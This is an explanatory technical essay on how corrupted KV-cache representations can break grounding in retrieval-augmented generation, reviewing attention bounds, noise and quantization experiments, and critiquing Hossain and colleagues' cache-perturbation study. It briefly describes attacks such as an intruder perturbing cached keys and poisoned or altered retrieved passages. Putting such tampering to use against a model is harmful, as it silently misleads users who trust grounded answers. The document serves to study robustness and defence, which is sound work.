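# Corrupted evidence representations in retrieval-augmented generation, and why grounding can fail when the documents are unchanged

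## What stands between a retrieved document and the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They combined two stores of knowledge. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. What the model can answer from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. The second is a searchable index of documents, in their case Wikipedia, which people can inspect, correct and replace without retraining the model.

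Much of RAG's appeal is that a reader can check an answer against the documents behind it. However, the model first converts the documents into a large set of numbers, and it uses those numbers instead of the text the reader sees while it writes. The numbers it computes from the evidence (the retrieved text that bears on the answer) form the evidence representation. Corruption is any difference, whatever the cause, between that representation and what the model itself would have computed from the full prompt at full numerical precision. The model can therefore answer from a corrupted representation even when the document is unchanged.

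### From the question to the prompt

Suppose a collection holds two passages that must be combined to answer the question "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" Passage A reads "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House." Passage B reads "Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen."

The retriever has to find both passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and ran each through an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). A second encoder turned the question into a vector, and the retriever returned the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with it. Passage A is easy to find because it names the building. Passage B mentions neither a building nor an architect, so a retriever may well rank it low. The search vectors are used only for ranking. The model receives the text of the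 passages and computes its own numbers from it, so the evidence representation is different from the vectors in the search index.

The system then assembles a prompt. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, write the whole procedure as

ŷ ~ p_θ(Y | I, q, S_q),

where I is the instruction, q the question, S_q the set of retrieved documents and θ the model's weights; the answer ŷ is a sample from the distribution that the model computes from all of these. The 2020 system paired the question with one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities. It is now common to put several passages into a single prompt. Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, for example, joined the best one, three or five passages to the system prompt and had the model process them in one pass. Before that pass, software cuts the prompt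 into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer.

### Keys, values and the cache

The model looks up a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In early layers it represents little more than the token itself, and in later layers it represents more of the context. Attention adds most of this context by moving information from one position to another.

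In each attention layer the model multiplies the hidden state x at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query q, a key k and a value v. The query works like a search term and the key like a label to match it against; the value holds the content that a match brings in. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the operation that combines them. For one query it is

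softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V.

Here K stacks the keys of all the tokens up to the current position, V stacks their values, and d is the number of components in a key. The product qKᵀ gives one score per token, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. For two tokens with scaled scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is about 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

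In the example, the query at "Utzon" in passage B can match the key at "Utzon" in passage A. The hidden state there then contains some information about the opera house, and so do the keys and values that higher layers compute from it. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so the same sentence produces different keys and values in different places. Later tokens have no effect because the model masks them. If the passages come before the question, an operator can therefore compute the passages' keys and values in advance.

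Huang, Di and Li (2026) describe the order in which the parts run in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens, stores their keys and values in the KV cache, and produces the first token of the answer. It then decodes the rest one token at a time. At each step, it computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token, adds the key and value to the cache, attends over the whole cache and picks the next token. When the answer is complete, software turns the tokens back into text. Huang and colleagues treat filling the cache and choosing the first token as separate stages because an error while the cache fills damages the stored context, whereas an error in choosing the first token affects that token directly.

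The cache saves the model from recomputing every key and value for each new token. The model therefore processes the retrieved passages only once, and from then on the cached keys and values are its "effective interface to retrieved evidence", as Asad and colleagues put it. Kwon and colleagues calculate that the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token for OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a passage of 100 tokens, which is well under a kilobyte as plain text, takes up about 80 megabytes. Operators therefore have good reason to compress caches, share them between users and keep them for reuse, and each of these practices can change the cached numbers.

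Until recently, a model's only working memory was its KV cache. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, describes open-weight families, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, that mix a few attention layers with many linear-attention layers. A linear-attention layer combines all the tokens so far into a fixed-size block of numbers, the recurrent state, instead of keeping an entry for each token. It rewrites this state at every token. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 8 of the 32 layers have a KV cache. According to *DASC* (2026), a study of how to store these states, models with trillions of parameters, such as Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, share this design. In such models, the evidence representation is partly in the cache and partly in the state, which has no separate slot for passage B. Asad and colleagues tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has only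 the cache.

### Correctness, faithfulness and evidence reliance

An answer can be correct without being grounded in the retrieved documents. Correctness means that the answer agrees with a reference answer. Grounding requires both faithfulness and evidence reliance. An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports every claim in it, and it relies on the evidence if it causally depends on it, so that changing the evidence would change the answer. The opera house question, whose reference answer is "Copenhagen", shows how an answer can have some of these properties without the others.

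| Answer | Where it came from | Correct | Faithful | Relies on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Copenhagen." | Passages A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Copenhagen." | The model's weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Copenhagen, in 1918." | Passages for the city, weights for the year | Yes | No | For the city only |
| "Aarhus." | Passage B, after someone changed the city in it | No | Yes | Yes |

Utzon was born in 1918, but neither passage gives his birth year. Checking only whether the answer contains "Copenhagen" would mark it as correct. The unsupported year can be found only by comparing the answer with the passages, and scoring that comparison automatically is a separate problem.

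Inspecting the text cannot distinguish the two answers that read simply "Copenhagen". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it post-rationalization when a model answers from its weights and then finds a passage to cite. In the paper's example, a model that has already learned the capital of Germany can cite a document that says "Berlin" without having used it. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal impact on it. This definition is stricter than support alone and close to grounding, applied to one citation at a time.

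They also looked for the behaviour in Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG. They took short statements from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to passages that had not served as sources for them, and ran the questions again. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when the model had earlier marked it as relevant but not cited it. So the model often attached citations by matching words. Whether the answers came from its weights is less certain, because the researchers left the passages that supported them in place.

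A more direct test of reliance is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. If someone rewrites passage B to say "Aarhus" and the model still answers "Copenhagen", the passage did not determine the answer. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered one assertion to support a chosen wrong answer, then measured how often this misled models on questions the models had answered correctly without documents. Averaged across three datasets, the rate was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher under instructions to put the documents first than under instructions that allowed models to fall back on prior knowledge. Relying more on false evidence makes answers less accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of grounding.

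### Four places where grounding can break

The retriever may fetch the wrong document. Yeh and Li distinguish relevant documents from random ones and from distracting ones, which resemble the question in meaning but do not help answer it. If the retriever returns passage A together with an article on Utzon's other buildings, the birthplace never enters the prompt. The model can still answer correctly. On Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Those answers counted towards accuracy, although they are very unlikely to have come from the documents.

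The text may be altered before the model receives it, through error or malice. *RAGStress* (2026), a different benchmark from the one by Zhou and colleagues despite the name, covers false facts, numeric typos, relevance poisoning and inserted contradictions, each at three levels of severity. A model that follows an altered passage is still grounded in the text it received, but that text differs from the original. Anyone who has the original can find the alteration by comparing the two.

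The representation may be corrupted even when the text is correct. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) formalize one version of this in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, where an intruder replaces a cached key k with k + δ without changing the prompt or the weights. Corruption can also be unintended. Quantization rounds the numbers to store them in fewer bits. Caches computed separately for each document lack the influence that the documents would have had on each other. Hardware faults flip bits, and software bugs can write one user's keys and values over another's. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) stress in *KVGUARD* that such overwriting may degrade the output without causing a crash. Corruption that causes no crash and leaves the output fluent is called silent corruption.

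Finally, the model may not use a sound representation. Yeh and Li gave Google's Gemma3-27B one relevant document for each trivia question that it could not answer without one. The version tuned to follow instructions still answered 27.8% of these questions wrongly and declined to answer another 7.0%. Some of those failures may result from the documents, since Yeh and Li also counted a document as relevant when it gave only part of the needed information. In the example, passage A by itself would qualify.

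Altered text is the only one of these failures that changes the documents. Bad retrieval leaves them unchanged but supplies the wrong ones. When the representation is corrupted or unused, the right passages appear in the prompt word for word, so searching the logs for a bad document finds nothing. The answers don't distinguish a corrupted representation from an unused one either, because in both cases the model may name the wrong city, or use knowledge stored in its weights and name the right one.

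### Single-turn prediction

Hossain and colleagues write that the effects of disturbed caches extend "beyond single-turn prediction" to RAG, but they do not define single-turn prediction. It can be taken to mean one prompt and one output with no retrieval step, as in classifying a sentence or answering a multiple-choice question. Their ordinary language tasks include SST-2, which involves classifying a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative, and SQuAD, which tests extractive question answering, where the answer is a span of words from a passage supplied with the question. For RAG they use HotpotQA, whose questions, like the one about the opera house, require at least two passages.

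By this definition SQuAD counts as single-turn prediction, because nothing searches for the passage. But the passage is in the prompt, prefill turns it into keys and values, and the model has to find the answer there, just as it would if a retriever had supplied the same text. SST-2 and closed-book question answering have no such evidence. SST-2 gives the model only the sentence to be judged, and closed-book question answering gives it only the question, so the model must rely on its weights. A comparison between RAG and single-turn prediction can therefore come out differently depending on whether SQuAD is grouped with the single-turn tasks because it has no retriever, or with RAG because its evidence is in the cache.

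## How can a small error in stored evidence change what the model reads?

A corrupted key does damage by changing the attention scores that later queries compute from it. The amount of damage depends on the size of the error, its direction relative to the query, and the scores of the other tokens in the cache.

### How far a score can move

Take one attention head, a query q and a cached key k, whose inner product gives the score q·k/√d. If corruption turns the key into k + δ, the score shifts by exactly q·δ/√d. The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so an error δ of length at most ε shifts the score by at most

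‖q‖ε/√d,

where ‖q‖ is the length of the query. The shift reaches this limit only if the error points along the query or directly against it. An error at right angles to the query leaves the score alone, however long it is. Random errors are usually closer to this harmless case: with 128 components per key, a typical random error moves the score about an eleventh as far as the limit allows. Ruiz Williams (2026), in *HeadQ*, also proves that adding the same vector to every key has no effect on attention. All the scores then rise or fall together, and the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

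Suppose a query for the opera house question scores "Copenhagen" in passage B at 3.0, "Sydney" in passage A at 2.5 and one other token at 1.0. Let √d = 2, ‖q‖ = 4 and ε = 0.5. The error can then shift a score by at most 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1.0. If it lowers the score for "Copenhagen" by the full 1.0, the attention weights change as follows.

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
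|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Copenhagen" (evidence) | 3.0 | 57% | 2.0 | 33% |
| "Sydney" (distractor) | 2.5 | 35% | 2.5 | 55% |
| Other | 1.0 | 8% | 1.0 | 12% |

The distractor's key has not changed, but its weight rises because the weights must add up to one. The head's output now contains more of the value stored for "Sydney" than of the value stored for "Copenhagen".

The outcome depends on the evidence's lead over the distractor, which was only 0.5. An error of length 0.25 could have erased that lead, as could an error of 0.125 in each key if one lowered the evidence's score and the other raised the distractor's. If the evidence had scored 6.0 instead of 3.0, the same drop of 1.0 would have reduced its weight only from 96% to 91%.

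Researchers often measure the damage to a cache by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the original vector and the altered one. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so it can miss the error in the example. If the evidence key points in the same direction as the query, a score of 3.0 means the key has length 1.5. The error shortens it to 1.0 without changing its direction, so the cosine similarity is still 1.

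### What the published bound covers

Hossain and colleagues state a similar bound for their intruder, but their theorem limits the change in the next-token scores, which the model computes at the end, one for each token in its vocabulary. The appendix version is ‖Δz‖ ≤ ε‖q‖, where Δz is the change in those scores.

The proof bounds the attention scores, as above, then moves to the next-token scores without justifying the step. The next-token scores also depend on the values, the rest of the layer, all the later layers and a final matrix that turns a hidden state into next-token scores. Multiplying that matrix by ten would make every change in the next-token scores ten times larger without changing ε or ‖q‖, so no inequality containing only ε and ‖q‖ can hold for every model. The main text gives the change only as of order ε‖q‖, which allows for a constant that depends on the model, but the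 proof does not supply one.

The two versions also use ε differently. In the main text, ε limits the total error across all keys (the square root of the summed squared lengths), so the attention scores taken together move by at most ‖q‖ε/√d. In the appendix, ε limits the error in each key, so each of the n scores can move by that much, and their combined movement can be up to √n times as large, or about 63 times for 4,000 tokens of retrieved text. Because the appendix drops the division by √d, its inequality still holds for attention scores when n is at most d, but d is 128 in many models and a prompt with several passages is far longer than that.

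Despite this growth, the change in one query's attention weights has a bound that does not depend on prompt length. *FAD-KV* (2026), a study of cache compression, shows that if every key error is at most ε, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most 2‖q‖ε/√d. It also shows that the head's output changes by at most 2V‖q‖ε/√d + E, where V is the length of the longest corrupted value vector and E is the largest error in any value vector. Value errors therefore add at most E to the change in output, whereas the query and the values can magnify the effect of a key error.

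Hossain and colleagues also assume that the scores stay within a bounded range, to limit how much a change in the scores can affect the softmax weights. This assumption is unnecessary because *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the weights differ by at most half as much as the scores, when both differences are measured in the same way. In the worked example, the score changes add up to 1.0, so the weight changes can add up to at most 0.5, and they actually add up to 0.49. The *FAD-KV* bound of 2.0 is uninformative here because the changes between two sets of weights can never add up to more than that.

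Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the sensitivity of a whole attention layer to changes in its input vectors can grow with the square root of the input length, n. On ordinary text in the older models BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root of n. Changing the input vectors alters the queries and values as well as the keys, so these rates do not directly apply to a cache in which only the keys are wrong.

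### Does layer normalisation hold errors in check?

After attention, the error passes through the later layers, which repeatedly rescale the hidden state. Hossain and colleagues argue that this rescaling, called layer normalisation, is "non-expansive", meaning that it never moves two inputs further apart. If so, the rescaling would at least not make an error larger.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale and offset. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the subtraction and division can enlarge a small error by a factor of up to 1/σ, so errors can grow whenever σ is below 1. For example, swapping the last two components of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) gives a vector 0.14 away from the original. After the subtraction and division, the two vectors are 1.73 apart, about twelve times as far.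 The same swap in (10, 20, 30) gives a vector 14.1 away from the original, and the distance shrinks to 1.73.

Hossain and colleagues point to the small constant that software adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. At a common setting of 10⁻⁵, this constant limits the growth only to a factor of about 316.

How often real models come near such factors is a separate question. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports errors that grew up to 147-fold over eight steps in a network that applies the same block repeatedly and whose states had almost no spread. Even there, every disturbed run the study tested eventually returned to its original end point. Layer normalisation can enlarge an error, but it keeps errors finite.

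### Noise, genuine caches and a single layer

We cannot tell from any of these bounds when an answer will change. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) studied that question experimentally in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*. They tested whether a model can answer from a cache that its own prefill did not produce, as it would have to if another model passed it a cache.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, on 200 SQuAD items with passages of at most 256 tokens. The model generated eight tokens for each item, and the item counted as correct if those tokens contained the answer. The model scored 0.665 when it worked from its own cache of the full passage. It still scored 0.180 when the researchers replaced the answer in the passage with a blank, and they call this score the floor.

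They then added random noise to the cache of the blanked passage. The second column can be calculated from the cosine similarity because the noise is almost at right angles to the original cached numbers.

| Cosine similarity to the original cache | Length of the noise relative to the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 0% | 0.180 |
| 0.9999 | 1.4% | 0.180 |
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 0.120 |
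| 0.995 | 10% | 0.005 |

The number of correct answers fell from 36 to 1. The blanked passage never contained the answer, so the noise cannot have destroyed it. Instead, the model lost its ability to answer from whatever remained. Chance may account for part of the drop to 24 correct answers at 0.999, but the drop at 0.995 is too large for that.

For comparison, Deng and colleagues gave the model the numbers from its own cache of the full passage, keeping the blanked version only where the two prompts did not line up. This cache was usable, scoring 0.445, even though its cosine similarity to the blanked cache (0.9949) was very slightly lower than that of the unusable noisy cache.

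The contrast between 0.445 and 0.005 is real, but it exaggerates the effect of noise itself. The genuine cache contained the answer and the noisy one did not, so noise could only lower a score of 0.180. The changes were also in different places. The noise altered every token, while the two genuine caches had identical keys and values before the blank, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. An average over the whole cache does not show that difference.

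A further test corrupted keys and values separately. Replacing about 5% of the components in the values with noise (13 of the 256 that each layer stores per token) left accuracy at 0.175, practically at the floor. The same damage to the keys reduced it to 0.018. This agrees with the *FAD-KV* bound, since a bad key changes the weight of every term in an average, whereas a bad value distorts one term.

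Next, Deng and colleagues took the cache of the full passage and corrupted only its first layer. Accuracy fell from 0.665 to 0.030, although the other 27 layers were unchanged. Corrupting more layers made little further difference, and with all 28 corrupted, accuracy was 0.005. If small losses accumulated from layer to layer, accuracy would have declined gradually as more layers were corrupted. However, the noise was much stronger in this test, at about 69% of a key's length instead of 10% (a cosine similarity of 0.822).

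Deng and colleagues repeated the test with real keys instead of noise, replacing each key with the nearest of 6,000 that the model had computed for other passages. Accuracy was 0.695 with the first layer replaced, 0.615 with eight layers replaced, and zero with all 28 replaced. The substitutes also had an average cosine similarity of 0.822 to the correct keys, and the researchers conclude that a key's origin matters more than its distance from the correct one.

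That conclusion is doubtful for the first layer, where keys depend only on the token and its position because no attention has taken place yet. The nearest of 6,000 keys will often belong to the same word in another passage and may be almost identical to the original. Matches in the first layer could therefore be much closer than the average of 0.822 across the whole model, and if they were, the noise was by far the larger disturbance.

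The result for all 28 layers is less open to this objection. The researchers also mixed each original key with its nearest substitute, this time starting from the blanked passage. A mixture that was one-quarter substitute scored 0.110, an equal mixture 0.005 and the substitute alone 0.000. Replacing every key in six other models, with 6 to 36 layers, left accuracy at or below 0.008, although the smallest model could hardly do the task even with its own cache. A key labels a particular token in a particular context, so it is not very surprising that a model fails when every label comes from some other text, even if each is the closest available.

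### Why the margin matters more than the distance

Deng and colleagues explain these failures by competition between keys. The softmax compares scores with each other rather than with a fixed threshold, so an error matters if it closes the gap between the right token and its nearest competitor. A small error can do this when the scores are close, even though a large error is harmless if it lies in a direction that no query uses. Their model has 12 query heads in each of 28 layers, so every new token involves 336 such comparisons.

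The model magnifies unnatural errors more than natural ones, but not by enough to explain a collapse. In the experiments, noise had about 1.5 times as much effect on the attention output as a displacement of the same size towards real keys. Competition remains a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it here comes mostly from ruling out alternatives.

Ruiz Williams provides more direct evidence from six models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The study ranked ways of rounding keys by how much they disturbed attention. Squared error in the keys predicted this ranking poorly, with rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.38 (1 would be a perfect match). Error in the attention scores, after subtracting any shift common to all tokens, predicted it much better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.997. In Qwen2-0.5B, one method had 40% less squared error than another but disturbed attention almost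 eight times as much.

Pythia-160M had the weakest correlation, 0.70, for a reason that supports the competition account. The predictor assumes that attention changes smoothly, but in this model the errors often changed which token received the most attention, and a smooth approximation fails at such a switch. Ruiz Williams also measured the effect on the next token. At all 48 places tested in GPT-2, errors along directions that change the scores altered the prediction more than equally large errors along directions that do not. So the size of an error in the cache is a poor guide to its effect, and not only in the model that Deng and colleagues used.

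### What one small model can show

The threshold they found, however, probably does depend on it. Qwen models add a learned constant, called a bias, to every key. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found components as large as 402 in the key biases of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The bias adds almost the same amount to every key's attention score, so the softmax largely cancels it, but it makes the key vectors very long.

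Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, measured how much of the keys' squared length comes from a component that all keys share. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this component accounts for at least 99.7%. Everything that distinguishes one token from another is in the remaining 0.3% or less, which corresponds to at most 5.5% of a key's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared component accounts for about 50% of the squared length.

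Zhang does not discuss the noise experiment, but the numbers fit it well. If the noise was proportional to the length of the keys in each layer, then in the first layer, at a cosine similarity of 0.9999, it was about a quarter as long as the distinguishing part, and accuracy did not change. At 0.999 the two were of similar length, and accuracy began to fall. At 0.995 the noise was almost twice as long. In the single-layer test, which always started with the first layer, it was more than twelve times as long. A separate run with one random seed is consistent with this. Destroying either of the first two layers left accuracy at zero, while accuracy was 0.155 after destroying layer 14 and 0.250 after destroying layer 27, compared with the floor of 0.180.

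The effect of these errors also depends on model size. In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated the noise of analog memory chips in the KV caches of nine models. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 12.4 to 81.0 in Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 6.9 to 11.2 in Qwen3-32B. Keeping the first 8 tokens and the most recent 120 free of this noise lowered the average perplexity across the nine models from 33.9 to 12.0, close to the 11.1 measured without noise.

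Noise did the least harm in the middle of the prompt, where retrieved passages usually sit, but this doesn't show that RAG is safe from it. Perplexity averages over every word of a text, so a model could lose the one passage that names Utzon's birthplace with hardly any effect on that average.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of an error also depends on the task. Recalling a short fact requires the model to attend to one span of text more than to the others, and tasks that draw on many tokens may tolerate more error. Their experiments show that a cache can be 99.5% similar to the original and still be useless, but not that other models fail at the same level of similarity.

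### Why rounding is often harmless

Operators routinely round cached numbers to 8 bits or fewer, even though 10% noise can ruin a cache. Deng and colleagues suggest that this compression works because its errors lie mostly in directions that don't affect attention. Their pilot measurement, on only six examples, gives evidence against this. At equal size, rounding errors disturbed the attention output slightly more than random noise did (0.153 against 0.129), and a larger share of them lay in directions that the queries use.

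A simpler explanation is that ordinary rounding errors are small. In the same pilot, rounding to 8-bit integers displaced the keys by 0.0048, about a tenth of the 0.05 used in the equal-size comparison. In the worked example, an error a tenth as long could lower the evidence score by at most 0.1. That would reduce the evidence's weight from 57% to 55%, still above the distractor's.

The effect of an error in a stored key depends on its size relative to the differences between keys. FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, spaces its values more widely as they get larger, and between 128 and 256 it can store only multiples of 16. If a large bias shared by all keys pushes a key component into that range, rounding can erase the much smaller differences between tokens. Zhang found that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems fell from 60.0% to 1.2% with an FP8 cache.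 A reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no key bias, fell only from 68.4% to 67.0% on a harder set.

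## What happens to grounding when only the stored evidence is corrupted?

In their noise experiments, Deng and colleagues tested whether a small model could still recall a fact from a passage. Hossain and colleagues tested grounding in RAG more directly by disturbing cached keys and measuring how the output changed on several kinds of task. They published their study in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

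### Three ways to disturb a key

The experiments used three kinds of perturbation, usually in a single layer. Noise adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every component of a key. Zeroing replaces a share of the keys with zeros. Rotation turns the keys through an angle without changing their length.

In the opera house example, the query's attention scores were 3.0 for "Copenhagen" and 2.5 for "Sydney". Zeroing the key for "Copenhagen" reduces its score to 0. The token stays in the cache, but its share of the attention falls from 57% to 6%. Turning the key 45° away from the query instead lowers its score to 2.1, below the score for "Sydney".

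Noise affects all the keys at once. With σ = 0.2, the strongest noise listed in the study's set-up, the two tokens in the example would swap places about one time in five. With σ = 5.0, which produced the study's most striking results, their order would be nearly random. How much a given σ affects a real model depends on the size of the model's keys and queries.

### The HotpotQA result

In the RAG test, the system answered HotpotQA questions from retrieved passages. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, estimated the probability that the passages entailed each answer. Hossain and colleagues call the average of these probabilities grounding fidelity, and count an answer as a hallucination if its probability is below 0.5. Both metrics measure whether answers are faithful to the passages, not whether they are correct or whether the system relied on the passages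 to produce them.

| Where the corruption entered | Mean entailment | Relative change | Change in unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.3245 | | |
| Query, before retrieval | 0.3216 | −0.9% | −1.0% |
| Retrieved context | 0.2874 | −11.4% | +5.0% |
| Generation | 0.3196 | −1.5% | 0.0% |

Only corruption of the context made much difference. Hossain and colleagues conclude that damage to the evidence affects the answer even when retrieval and generation both work properly. This is expected from how attention works, but the experiment is weak support for it.

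Faithfulness was already poor before any corruption. The mean score was 0.3245, so at most 65% of the answers can have scored 0.5 or higher, even if all the others scored zero. At least 35% therefore scored below 0.5 and counted as unsupported in the clean run, yet the first version of the paper describes the 5% rise as coming on top of a low baseline. The scores may be low partly because HotpotQA answers are often a bare name or date, and it is unclear what it means for a passage to entail "Copenhagen".

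The results table also omits the model, the strength of the noise, the number of questions and any margin of error. The changes in the rate of unsupported answers are all whole percentage points, as they would be with 100 questions. In that case, a rise of five points would be a net change of five answers. Even if no answers had moved the other way, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The fall in mean entailment could be more reliable, since the mean uses every score and not only those that cross 0.5. Hossain and colleagues write that the effect was consistent across runs, but the table does not show how much the runs varied.

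### Was it the cache that they corrupted?

It is also unclear whether the RAG test corrupted cached keys at all. The first version describes the three conditions as query corruption, context corruption and generation corruption. Query corruption happens before retrieval, when the generator has read nothing and has no cached keys to corrupt, so that condition must have changed something else. The authors explain the small effect of generation corruption by saying that "adversarial instructions alone cannot override grounding". Instructions are text, and if the context was also altered as text, the test shows what happens when a model reads damaged documents, rather than when its representation of intact documents is damaged.

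The choice of generator adds to the doubt. The paper is mostly about decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, in which the prompt and the answer share one cache. But the first version names flan-t5-base as the generator for HotpotQA, and *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists it as an encoder-decoder model. In such a model, an encoder reads the question and passages, and a separate decoder writes the answer while attending to the encoder's output. The decoder's own cache of earlier tokens covers only the answer so far.

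This could explain why corrupting generation had little effect. If the perturbation went into the decoder's own cache, it reached a few answer tokens and none of the evidence. The small drop from 0.3245 to 0.3196 would then be a poor measure of how well intact evidence protects an answer.

### Classification and extraction

The effects were much larger on SST-2, the sentiment task, and on SQuAD. The SQuAD score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Hossain and colleagues disturbed layer 3 in both cases.

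| Perturbation | SST-2 accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 77.4 |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 88.0% | 65.4 |
| Noise, σ = 3.0 | 75.5% | 13.3 |
| Noise, σ = 5.0 | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Zeroing, 50% | 90.0% | 63.0 |
| Zeroing, 80% | 89.5% | 67.1 |
| Rotation, 90° | 88.5% | not reported |
| Rotation, 180° | 90.5% | not reported |

The paper's most dramatic result, a fall from 77.4 to 7.2, comes from noise 25 times as strong as the maximum in the set-up. Even the mildest noise in the table is five times that maximum. The set-up also limits zeroing to 5% of the keys and rotation to 45°. These figures therefore show the effects of severe damage and can't be used to predict the effect of a small numerical error.

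Some of the other entries look like sampling error. Zeroing 80% of the keys reduced SQuAD performance less than zeroing 50% did. All the SST-2 accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 200 sentences instead of the full validation set of 872. In a sample of 200, the drop in accuracy under a 180° rotation would amount to one sentence. Rotating a key by 180° reverses the sign of its score, so the best match becomes the worst. If the perturbation worked as described, the classifier barely depended on attention in that layer.

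The two scores also have different floors, since guessing gets about half of the SST-2 sentences right, while irrelevant answers on SQuAD score close to zero. At σ = 5.0, the classifier had lost 21.5 of the roughly 41 points between its original accuracy and guessing, a little over half. The SQuAD score had fallen by 90.7%. Extraction still degrades more, but the difference is smaller than it appears when the 90.7% is compared with the classifier's relative drop of 23.6%.

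### Does weaker corruption do anything?

The first version includes further tests of strength, layer and timing, mainly on DistilBERT, a small encoder that classifies a sentence in one pass and normally has no KV cache.

One of these tests used noise within the range given in the set-up. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.0 points at σ = 0.05 but rose by 2.6 points at σ = 0.1, so the results show no steady effect. According to the description, the noise was added to "attention and feedforward weights". If so, the test did not concern the cache. In another test on the same model, layer and task, accuracy fell by 22.5 to 40 points under noise labelled low, medium and high. Either the labels stand for different strengths in the two tests, or the results contradict each other.

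GPT-2 Medium, which does have a KV cache, showed almost no change in the same comparison. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to its greater depth. Another possibility is that the model read and classified each sentence in a single pass, in which case changing the stored keys after that pass could not affect the prediction.

A table in the first version raises the same concern. In GPT-2, a perturbation of length 6.16 in layer 6 changed the next-token scores by 0.14. A perturbation of length 0.00 in layer 3 changed them by 0.13, and another of length 0.00 in LLaMA-2 changed them by 0.14. Hossain and colleagues present these results as confirmation that the measured changes stay well below their theoretical bound. However, the bound is zero when the perturbation is zero, so a change of 0.13 would exceed it, unless the lengths were small enough to round to 0.00. If they were exactly zero,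 about 0.13 of the change is background variation, and the large perturbation added almost nothing.

In the timing test, DistilBERT lost 38.5 points under continuous corruption, 6 when every fifth step was corrupted, and 3.5 when every tenth step was. If a step was one pass through the model, the intermittent schedules left most of the sentences undisturbed, which would explain the smaller losses. A fifth of 38.5 is 7.7 and a tenth is 3.9, both close to the measured losses. Hossain and colleagues instead infer that the model recovers between injections, but DistilBERT does not write its answer token by token, so it has no decoding steps in which to recover.

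They also measured how far corruption shifted next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Rotation produced a divergence of 0.57 in GPT-2 Medium, and zeroing produced 0.20 in LLaMA-2 7B. By comparison, they report values below 0.05 for different random seeds. These two results are the study's best evidence that disturbing keys changes a decoder-only model's predictions. Noise in GPT-2 Small produced a divergence of only 0.01, within the range of 0.01 to 0.03 they found with dropout, a routine source of randomness.

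### Agents and defences

Hossain and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in three agent frameworks, which let a model work through a task in several steps and use tools. With ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, the success rate was 33.3% with and without corruption. With AutoGPT, which breaks a goal into subtasks, it was 0% in both conditions. For Toolformer, in which the model calls software tools, they report no loss but give no success rate.

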